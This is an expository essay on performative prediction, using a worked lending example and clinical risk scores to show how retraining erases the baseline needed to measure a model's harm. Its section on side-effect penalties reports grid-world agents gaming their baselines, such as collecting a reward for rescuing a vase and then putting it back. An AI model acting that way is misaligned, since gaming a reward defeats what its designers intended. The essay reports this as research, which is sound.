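# Performative prediction and the loss of a pre-deployment baseline

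## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is prediction in which using the model changes the data or outcomes it predicts. The standard example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the idea into machine learning. A bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate to cover that risk. The high rate makes the repayments harder to meet, so the applicant becomes more likely to default. If the applicant does default, the bank's records will show a risky borrower and a correct forecast, but not how much of the risk came from the rate.

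Traffic forecasts tend to work the other way. When a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. This forecast is self-negating, whereas the lender's is self-fulfilling because it helps bring about the outcome it predicts. A self-negating forecast soon produces visible errors, but a self-fulfilling one looks accurate, which makes it much harder to judge whether the model does harm.

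The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that carries out an act instead of describing one, such as "I apologize". The term does not imply harm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes US school districts that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that schools can help those with poor prospects. If the help works, the forecast of failure turns out wrong, as the district intended. The survey also describes two ways a lending model can alter its own data. The interest rate changes who defaults, and applicants may change their payment patterns or other financial details once they know that a model weighs them. The survey rates this gaming as harder to fix than the effect of the interest rate, which a bank could in principle account for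 by making its default forecasts conditional on the rate it charges.

### An old doubt about forecasting

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped to found game theory, published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in English in Friedman, 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He compared the forecaster and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who could keep trying to outguess each other indefinitely. Morgenstern thought this problem was specific to the social world (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). A forecast of a natural event does not affect the event in this way.

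Two formal replies appeared in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), was about market prices, and a separate paper by Herbert Simon was about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction could alter events and still come true.

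When a forecaster publishes a forecast p, the response function R gives the outcome R(p) that follows, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher, so if R has no jumps, it must equal p somewhere from 0 to 1. The proof for many quantities at once uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

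This argument shows that a correct forecast exists but gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief yields a different correct answer. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a richer setting, a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. There can also be several correct forecasts. In a bank run, where people do what they expect others to do, a forecast of calm and a forecast of panic may each come true if published, so the forecaster's choice between them can determine what happens.

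### Distribution maps, stable points and optima

Standard machine learning theory doesn't account for predictions that change the data, because it assumes a fixed data distribution and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on it, where loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of people's features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. They interpret the map causally, so D(θ) is the distribution that would result if someone intervened and set the model to θ.

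The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always yields the same data, whatever came before it. This is a simplification, since real borrowers carry debts and credit records from one year to the next. Some later work drops the assumption.

Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that a possibly different model φ produces. Three definitions follow.

- The **performative risk** of a model is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces: PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).
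- A **stable point** is a model that is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Formally, θ_S is stable if no other θ gives a lower value of Risk(θ, D(θ_S)).
- A **performative optimum** is the model with the lowest performative risk of all candidates: θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The formulas for the last two differ only in the argument of D. For a stable point, the lender compares models on the same data, while for an optimum it evaluates each model on the data that model would produce. Neither property implies the other, and the two are guaranteed to coincide only if deployment doesn't change the data.

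A lender can check that its model is stable by collecting data under that model, refitting, and seeing whether it gets the same model back. To check that the model is optimal, the lender would need to know how every rival model would perform on the data that rival would bring about, which its existing data do not show. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing people hear inside an echo chamber challenges what they already believe.

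A stable point need not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example that can be read as a forecast of the probability of a jam on a certain road. If the forecast is below one half, every driver takes the road and it jams; otherwise, every driver avoids it and it stays clear. Refitting to the latest data therefore makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The 1954 argument fails here because the drivers' response jumps at one half.

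Randomising gets round the jump. If a service chose each morning by coin toss between a forecast just under one half and one just over it, jams would occur on about half of all days. Its forecasts would be right on average but give drivers no information about any particular morning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always efficiently find forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, however the forecasts influence those outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) contains a stability result for mixtures of models that also holds for any distribution map.

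For a single model, the usual guarantees require a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. This limit, called the sensitivity and written ε, is the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When ε is small enough relative to the curvature of the loss, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point.

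### Learning and steering

Once the data depend on the model, there are two ways to achieve a low loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them with an identity. Suppose φ is the model now in use and θ is a proposed replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term Risk(θ, D(φ)) measures how well the new model fits people as they are under the current one. Lowering it is learning in the usual machine learning sense. The bracketed term measures how much the loss changes because the new model moves the data. Making it negative is steering, where the loss falls because people or outcomes have moved to where the model predicts them more easily. We can't tell from a lower average loss alone whether learning or steering produced it.

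### A lender with two kinds of applicant

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the example to lending, a natural fit, with outcome 1 for repayment. The version below uses 1 for default, but the algebra is the same.

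Let X be +1 for applicants with a risky-looking record and −1 for applicants with a safe-looking one. The lender forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, so a larger θ means a sharper distinction between the groups. The true probability of default is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

The number μ is the difference that the record makes by itself. The last term, the performative part, is ε times the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. With ε = 0.2, a forecast ten percentage points above 50% adds two points to the applicant's real chance of default by raising the interest rate. A forecast below 50% brings a cheaper loan and lowers the chance of default by the same rule. The constant ε is also the sensitivity of the example's distribution map. The forecast changes only outcomes, not X, so nobody is gaming the model.

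The lender's loss is the squared difference between the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and the forecast. To find the stable point, suppose that a model φ is in use. The default rate in each group is then 1/2 + (μ + εφ)X. Under squared loss the best forecast for a group is its actual default rate, so refitting gives θ = μ + εφ. A stable model gets itself back, which requires θ = μ + εθ, and therefore

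θ_S = μ/(1 − ε).

The optimum takes one more step, because the data have to move along with the candidate model. The expected squared error for a group is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the gap between the default rate and the forecast. The variance is 1/4 − (μ + εθ)², and the gap squared is (μ + εθ − θ)². Adding them and cancelling gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The share of applicants in each group drops out, since X² is 1 for everybody. Setting the derivative to zero gives

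θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε).

When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable point is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the optimum is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.333. The table shows figures for the risky group, X = +1, under four models. Each figure for the safe group is 100% minus the risky group's.

| Model θ | Forecast default, X = +1 | Actual default, X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same forecast for everyone) | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
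| 0.2 (best fit to the data from θ = 0) | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable point) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (performative optimum) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The model with θ = 0.2 describes the applicants correctly until the lender uses it. Its forecast that 70% of the risky group will default then raises that group's default rate to 74%. At the stable point, the forecast and the outcome agree, which makes it a simple case of the correct public forecast of 1954. For the risky group, a forecast default rate of p leads to an actual rate of R(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, and the two are equal at p = 0.75.

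The optimal forecasts overstate the risky group's default rate by nearly seven percentage points, yet they give the lowest possible average loss. Squared loss penalises uncertainty in the outcome as well as forecast error, and an outcome that happens 77% of the time is slightly less uncertain than one that happens 75% of the time. By exaggerating, the lender pushes the risky group a little further towards default and the safe group a little further towards repayment, which makes both easier to predict.

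The identity for learning and steering can be used to quantify this for a lender at the stable point, 0.25, that is considering a move to 0.333. On current data, the new model's loss is 0.1944, compared with 0.1875 for the present model, because it fits today's borrowers less well. Deploying it would change who defaults, and that steering would lower the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. A lender that judged the new model only on current data would therefore reject it, even though deploying it would reduce the lender's loss. That reduction would come entirely from the change in who defaults.

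## Choosing the comparison that defines harm

At the stable point of the lending example, 75% of applicants with a risky-looking record default. That figure doesn't show whether the model has harmed them. A model harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been otherwise, so an evaluator has to specify the alternative before measuring harm. The outcomes under that alternative are the baseline.

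For now, let θ = 0 stand for the world with no model, since a forecast of 50% for everybody leaves each group's default rate where the record alone puts it. Default in the risky group is then 70%. It rises to 75% at the stable point and to 76.7% at the performative optimum, so the model with the lowest average loss harms the risky group most. Default in the safe group falls by the same amounts, from 30% to 25% and then 23.3%. If the groups are the same size, the overall default rate is 50% in all three cases, and an evaluator who looked only at that rate would find no effect. If the risky group makes up a fifth of applicants, the overall rate falls from 38% to 35% and then to 34%, so the lender could truthfully report that its model had reduced defaults.

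### The candidate baselines

The most familiar baseline is the policy in force before the model. Because that policy was actually used, the lender may have records of it. But other conditions also change after a launch. If a recession raised defaults, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly count the whole rise as an effect of the model. The old policy may also have been harsh. Suppose that loan officers used to set rates by hand and penalised a risky record as heavily as a model with θ = 0.4 would. The risky group's default rate would have been 78%, and the move to the stable model would have lowered it by three percentage points.

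A second possible baseline is the world as it would be today without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) defines the "deployment effect" of a prediction system as the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it. This comparison separates the model's effect from that of a recession, because the recession would happen with or without the model. But once everyone is subject to the model, nobody can observe outcomes without it.

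An organisation that is going to use some model anyway may care more about how one model compares with another than with having no model. Boeken and colleagues call the difference between a new version and the one before it the "retraining effect", and their small simulation shows how much it can differ from the deployment effect. A system flags people whose predicted risk of a bad outcome is above one half, and staff then step in to prevent it. The first version works well. The developers then retrain it on data in which the people at highest risk came to no harm because staff had protected them. The new version therefore underestimates their risk, and outcomes get worse. If the refit is exact, no forecast reaches one half and nobody gets help. Outcomes then return to their level without the system, so the new version is harmful compared with the first but makes no difference compared with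 having no system.

In the lending example, comparing each model with the previous version errs the other way, by understating the harm. If the lender starts from θ = 0 and keeps retraining, the risky group's default rate goes from 70% to 74%, 74.8% and 74.96%, approaching 75%. The increases are 4 points, then 0.8, then 0.16, and they reach zero at the stable point. A lender that checked each release only against the last one would then measure no harm, although the risky group's default rate would still be five points higher than with no model.

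Finally, the evaluator could compare the model with what would happen if the lender withdrew it now. This comparison is the one that matters when deciding whether to switch the model off. In the basic framework, where past models have no lasting effect, withdrawal restores the 70% rate. If real borrowers' debts and credit records kept half of the change in place, the risky group's rate after withdrawal would be 72.5%, and the measured harm would be 2.5 points instead of five. Lasting damage makes a model look better on this comparison because withdrawing it would undo less.

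The table compares each of these baselines with the stable model, under which 75% of the risky group and 25% of the safe group default.

| Baseline | Risky group's default rate under it | Stable model's effect on risky group | Stable model's effect on safe group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier loan officers (as θ = 0.4) | 78% | 3 points lower | 3 points higher |
| No model today (θ = 0) | 70% | 5 points higher | 5 points lower |
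| Rival model (the performative optimum) | 76.7% | 1.7 points lower | 1.7 points higher |
| Previous version, after retraining settles | 75% | none | none |
| Withdrawal now, if half the change persists | 72.5% | 2.5 points higher | 2.5 points lower |

The correct row depends on the purpose of the comparison. A borrower seeking compensation for past damage needs the no-model row or the loan officers' row, depending on what the lender would have done without the model. A regulator deciding whether to order the model's removal needs the withdrawal row, and should ask separately about damage that removal can't repair.

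### Why performative risk can't supply the answer

Performative risk measures the error in the lender's forecasts. Under squared loss, it stays the same if we relabel repayment as 1 and default as 0 and replace each forecast p with 1 − p. Because it doesn't depend on which outcome is good, it can't measure whether people are better off. In the earlier table of four models, for example, θ = 0 had the highest performative risk but the lowest default rate for the risky group.

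The formalism also need not include a "no model" case, because the distribution map covers only sets of model parameters. In the lending example, θ = 0 can stand in for having no model only because of how the example defines the performative term. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) also uses zero parameters this way, for a family of problems in which the model's effect is simply added to the data. In those problems, deploying a model with all its parameters at zero yields data free of performative effects.

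The device can fail outside such families. A hospital system that reported zero risk for every patient would probably reassure the staff, which is different from having no system. Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a separate switch to the causal model. When the switch is off, the prediction does not affect the outcome, whatever its value.

### Choosing a loss that rewards good outcomes

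A defender of the framework can reply that we can choose the loss function. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts squared error, which does not measure whether outcomes are good, with the loss 1 − y, where y = 1 is the good outcome. Minimizing the second loss means making good outcomes more common, regardless of predictive accuracy. In the lending example y = 1 means default, so the equivalent loss is y.

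In the example, that loss gives mixed results. If the lender can give each applicant any forecast it likes, it minimises the loss by forecasting 0% for everybody, which gets everybody the cheapest loan. Default falls to 60% in the risky group and 20% in the safe group, ten points below the no-model rates, but the forecasts are badly wrong and the loss does not account for whether the lender can afford the loans. If instead the lender must keep to forecasts of the form 1/2 + θX, and a fifth of applicants are in the risky group, the same loss is lowest at θ = 0.5, the sharpest distinction possible. The overall default rate falls to 32%, but 80% of the risky group default, more than under any model in the earlier table. Minimising an outcome-based loss averaged over everyone can therefore harm a minority more than minimising squared error does.

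Miller and colleagues suggest a compromise for lending that keeps an accuracy loss and adds a penalty when the average outcome strays from a target, such as an acceptable default rate. They also point out that retraining does not respond to such a penalty. For example, suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a penalty of λ is added to the squared loss for each default in the risky group. The performative optimum moves from 0.333 to (0.4 − 0.1λ)/1.2, which reaches θ = 0 when λ = 4. Retraining still ends at 0.25 for every value of λ. When the lender refits to data it has already collected, the defaults in those data are fixed, so the penalty is the same for every candidate model and can't affect which one has the lowest loss.

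Kim and Perdomo prove that, under certain conditions, a single predictor can supply a near-optimal decision rule for each of many losses, including losses that conflict, so there is no need to commit to one loss in advance. The predictor estimates how likely the outcome is for each kind of person under each available decision. Their algorithm learns it from data with randomly assigned decisions. Where the predictions affect only outcomes, as in the lending example, this is a serious answer to the complaint that the framework is only about accuracy.

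A loss function ranks models against one another, but the model with the lowest loss can still leave people worse off than no model would. To say that a model does harm, the evaluator has to include the no-model baseline among the options or, as with the penalty that Miller and colleagues describe, pick a target.

### Counterfactual accounts of harm

Philosophers have worked on this choice for individuals. On the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula by comparing what the person got with what she would have got under a chosen default action. Her harm is the expected value of

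max{0, utility under the default action − actual utility},

given everything known about her case. The maximum means that a gain for one person can't cancel a loss for another.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but treatment 1 kills nobody. Half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1.

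Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default action equals expected benefit minus expected harm. In the lending example with equal groups, the average default rate stays at 50% because the benefit and harm cancel out. If a higher interest rate never helps anyone repay and a lower one never hinders anyone, the stable model causes 2.5 defaults for every 100 applicants and prevents another 2.5. The performatively optimal model causes about 3.3 and prevents about 3.3.

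In a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues measured harm against a default of no drug. They found that a dose below the one with the greatest average effect reduced harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

The first difficulty with this account is that even a perfect experiment wouldn't settle the amount of harm. If the lender randomly assigned applicants to the two policies, it would learn that 70% of the risky group default under one and 75% under the other, but not whether the same people would default under both. The model could be causing anywhere from 5 to 30 defaults per 100 risky applicants, with any above 5 offset by defaults it prevents. Settling on a figure requires a causal assumption, such as that higher rates never prevent a default.

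Another difficulty is pre-emption. Suppose a rival bank would have offered the same borrower the same ruinous rate. She would have defaulted anyway, so by the simple comparison, the bank that made the loan did her no harm. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along selected causal paths, which here means ignoring the bank's effect on what its rival does.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, since the definition doesn't determine which paths to count. They instead use a formal theory of actual causation that can hold some facts as they were, such as the rival making no loan. They also replace the default action with a default level of utility. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default level and worse than an alternative outcome.

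The default level is meant to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. A waiter who gets no tip has lost something he could expect in the United States, but not in a country without tipping. Similarly, whether a bank harms an applicant by refusing a loan depends on whether the applicant had any claim to one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default. They regard disagreement about it as a feature of their account, because it shows what the dispute is really about.

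The choice of alternatives to compare against can be just as contentious. In one example from the literature, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but Bob, the self-driving car's driver, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If its only other option was to hit the vehicle, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. The manufacturer can't use that defence if alerting Bob was a real option and he could have steered clear.

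Each side has counterexamples to the other's account. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who gives the standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare and terrible reaction. If the standard medicine is also the default action, there is no harm under the formula of Richens and colleagues. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default in this case is no treatment.

One counterexample to the theory of Beckers and colleagues involves an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. A sniper shoots the soldier, and a different sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. Their theory counts the officer as harming the soldier, though the officer couldn't have changed the outcome. Checking whether a case meets their definition is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases to involve few variables, but the drug model already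 has continuous ranges of doses and outcomes.

### Baselines from work on side effects

Researchers who train AI agents by reward face a similar choice. An agent told to carry a box across a room should avoid breaking a vase on the way. One way to discourage such damage is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for any departure from a baseline state of the world. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds, each of which corresponds to a way of judging a lending model.

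- **Starting state.** The agent pays for any difference from the world as it was at the outset, even one it didn't cause. In one test a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three penalties tried with this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. The equivalent for a lender is the before-and-after comparison, which holds the model responsible for a recession.
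- **Inaction.** Here the comparison is with the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing throughout, much like the no-model baseline. It removes the reason to interfere with the sushi but can create another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt sometimes collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken had it done nothing.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The agent compares the present with what would have happened had it skipped only its last action. This prevented both kinds of bad behaviour in the tests. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by simulating the future from both states. Comparing each retrained model with the one before has the same weakness, and harm that the first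 version did becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Even the stepwise baseline depends on what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say one is hard to define without reference to the particular task. A lender faces the same problem if "no model" means no lending, because almost any loan may then look beneficial. A more demanding baseline is a lender that still sets rates competently without the model, but the evaluator would have to specify those rates.

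## How deployment and retraining erase the comparison

Before the lender uses any model, its records show that 70% of the risky group default when everybody gets the same forecast. The lender needs this figure to compare outcomes with and without a model, but after a few rounds of ordinary retraining, neither the model nor its latest training data contains it.

The lender fits its first model to those records, gets θ = 0.2 and applies it to every applicant. From then on, each new record describes someone whose interest rate depended on a forecast. Liley, Emerson and colleagues express this change in causal notation in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). A model fitted to the original records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among people with features X. A model fitted to the later records estimates E[Y | X, do(score)], the average outcome among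 the same kind of people when someone gives their scores to those who can act on them. Once everybody gets a score, nobody can observe E[Y | X].

The lender then refits the model on the new records. The risky group's default rate is now 74%, and the lender treats this as a fact about people with risky-looking records, although four points of it come from the interest rates it charged. Because the old model forecast 70%, borrowers seem to have changed. Liley and colleagues describe the mistake as blaming drift, a change in the world that the model had no part in, for errors that the response to the model caused.

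Finally, the lender drops the older records as out of date, which discards its only data from before the model. Updating does have a good rationale. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that prediction models in medicine need regular updating because patient populations, treatments and methods of measurement change. Keeping the old records in the training set only slows the process. If the lender weights all past rounds equally, its fourth refit yields θ = 0.232, compared with 0.2496 when it uses only the latest round. Both sequences approach 0.25, since even with equal weighting the pre-model records make up a shrinking share of the total.

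### Why retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved when this process converges. Let G(θ) be the model that the lender gets by deploying θ, collecting data and refitting. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. Its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of change in θ, so it has a single, well-defined minimum.
- The loss is β-smooth in the data. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β.
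- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

Under these conditions there is exactly one stable point θ_S, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. After k refits,

‖θ_k − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖,

where the double bars denote distance.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that the lender might deploy. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. Smoothness then implies that the slope of the average loss, measured at the same candidate model, differs between the two datasets by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. At G(φ) the slope is zero on φ's data, so on θ's data it is at most βε‖θ − φ‖. Since the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, G(φ) can't be far from the minimum on θ's data, which is G(θ):

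‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting always brings two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one model that refitting leaves unchanged. Setting φ = θ_S and applying the inequality k times gives the convergence rate.

In the lending example, the squared loss has γ = 2 and β = 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε = 0.2, each refit removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable point. The table shows the risky group, X = +1.

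| Refits so far | Model θ | Forecast default | Actual default | Forecast error | Rise above no-model rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 1 | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.16 points | 4.96 points |
| Limit | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 5 points |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. A team monitoring forecast error would see it fall by four fifths with each release and reasonably think retraining was working. Meanwhile, extra defaults rise toward five per hundred applicants and stay near that level for as long as the lender keeps the model.

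The end state also does not depend on the starting point. If the lender had begun with the harsh loan officers, whose decisions matched a model with θ = 0.4, retraining would have moved θ to 0.28, 0.256 and then 0.2512, approaching the same 0.25. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that the starting point's effect fades even when outside conditions never settle, provided the model's influence stays below a fixed limit. Two lenders facing the same changing economy, one starting at θ = 0 and the other at θ = 0.4, would have models within 0.001 of each other after four refits.

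Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. With a loss proportional to yθ, which is convex but not strongly convex, and an outcome y equal to εθ, the refitted model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Doctors and schools often act when a prediction crosses a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can switch a person from no help to full help. The distribution map then has a jump, and no finite ε can bound its sensitivity to the model.

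Retraining can still converge when the model's influence is strong. Hardt studies outcomes that are the sum of a stable signal, which the model doesn't affect, and a multiple of the prediction. If a video platform predicts watch time, the stable signal might be a video's quality, and the second part arises because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If the multiple exceeds 1, ordinary retraining under squared loss diverges. Adding a large enough penalty on the size of predictions, a routine step in machine learning, makes it converge. The penalty leaves predictions too small even at the fixed point, so some forecast error remains.

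### When past models leave a mark

In the basic framework, withdrawing the model brings the 70% default rate back at once, because the framework assumes that past models leave no trace in the data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop the assumption. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model:

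d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

In one of their examples, a fixed share of the population responds to the current model each round while the rest stay as they were. If that share is half and the lender withdraws the stable model, default in the risky group falls from 75% to 72.5%, then to 71.25% and 70.6%, approaching 70%. An evaluator who measured the change one round after withdrawal would find half of the true effect.

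Here, withdrawing the model slowly but completely restores the pre-deployment distribution, if having no model counts as one of the options. This holds under a general condition that Brown and colleagues call joint sensitivity below 1. Roughly, the difference between two populations must shrink each round if both face the same model. Each model then leads to a single long-run distribution, whatever came before it. Retraining needs a stricter condition than before to converge. For squared loss in their example, ε must be below 1/2 instead of below 1.

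Lasting damage violates the joint sensitivity condition. Suppose the same 1,000 risky applicants borrow every year. Of these, 700 default at any interest rate, 250 always repay, and 50 repay at the no-model rate but default at the higher rate set by the stable model. Suppose also that half of those who default because of the higher rate are left with debts that make them default on every later loan, whatever its rate.

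In the first year 750 people default. If the lender then withdraws the model, 25 of the 50 recover and the other 25 don't, so the default rate falls to 72.5% and stays there. If the lender waits another year, half of the 25 who would have recovered no longer do, and withdrawal lowers the rate only to 73.75%. After three years, withdrawal lowers it only to 74.4%. The longer the model runs, the less withdrawal lowers the rate, until it has no effect.

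The lender's records look the same throughout. Each year 750 of the 1,000 default, matching the 75% forecast, and refitting returns the same model. The records therefore don't show how much of the harm has become irreversible.

People may also respond to a model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants drawn from a public credit dataset. One group adjusted its features to the current model, another to the previous model, and the third to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. When the lender retrained only every third round, the gap narrowed slightly to 2.09%.

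Two results from 2026 deal with more general kinds of history. One is Hardt's result on drifting conditions. The other, in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, allows the data in each round to depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. It applies to no-regret learning methods, whose average loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero over a long run. Refitting to the whole history is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex.

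Under any of these methods, the sequence of deployed models is stable in the sense that, in the long run, no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data the sequence produced. The proof uses the fact that the learner chooses each model before that round's data arrive. The difference between expected and observed losses is therefore noise that averages to zero, and the no-regret property bounds what remains.

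This guarantee covers the whole sequence of models, so the individual models need not converge. It also gives no information about harm, even if one of the models being compared represents having no model. At the lender's stable point, the deployed model has a loss of 0.1875 on current data. θ = 0 has a higher loss, 0.25, because its 50% forecast fits current borrowers badly. The comparison leaves out how many of them would have repaid if the lender had used θ = 0 all along.

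### Risk scores and treated patients

In medicine, a high risk score usually prompts treatment that lowers the risk, as in the simulation by Boeken and colleagues. A score refitted to the treated patients then underestimates their risk without treatment. Liley and colleagues give the simple example of influenza, where a risk assessment in an unvaccinated population leads to mass vaccination. The following year's data contain few influenza cases, so a new assessment fitted to them makes vaccination look unnecessary.

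The error can also affect a single risk factor. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the chance of emergency admission, and doctors respond by taking patients off it. If analysts then retrain the score by linking the original prescriptions to the later admissions, it will underestimate the drug's danger. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis on a general ward. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent many of the predicted episodes, so the model appears to overestimate risk. Recalibrating it to the new data would lower its risk estimates for the patients who need the warnings. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

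Liley and colleagues studied repeated updates of this kind, which they call naive updating. A higher score brings more treatment, which lowers the observed risk and therefore the next score. A lower score has the reverse effect, so the scores overshoot in alternate directions. They may converge to values that match the risk observed after people act on them, or they may alternate between two values indefinitely.

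*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who can illustrate both outcomes. His risk of a blood clot is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. Suppose treatment intensity rises in proportion to his score and reaches its maximum at a score of 60%. The first score is 50%, and the resulting treatment cuts his risk to 16.7%. The next score is 16.7%, which prompts so little treatment that his risk rises to 38.9%. The scores after that are 38.9%, 24.1% and 34.0%, and they eventually settle at 30%, the stable value given in the paper. At that point the score is exactly right, but he gets only half the treatment that would cut his risk to 10%.

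If doctors treat more readily and give full treatment at a score of 40%, the scores never settle. They go from 50% to 10%, then 40%, then 10% again, and the patient receives full treatment in one period and a quarter of it in the next.

Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which each update uses a more accurate fitting procedure, yet measured performance falls because the previous score has changed the patients. Managers who saw only the measured performance might reject the better method.

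How often this happens in hospitals is less clear, since most of the evidence is mathematical. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, notes that few of the models researchers develop reach practice and suggests that many of those that do lack an updating strategy. A model that nobody refits can't suffer from naive updating, although it may go out of date. But the problem does arise at national scale. Scotland's newest score for emergency admissions, introduced in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, uses the 2013–18 health records of about 4.8 million residents. Earlier scores were already in use. To the extent that doctors acted on those scores and prevented admissions, the records understate patients' untreated risk. The paper discusses safe updating as an open challenge.

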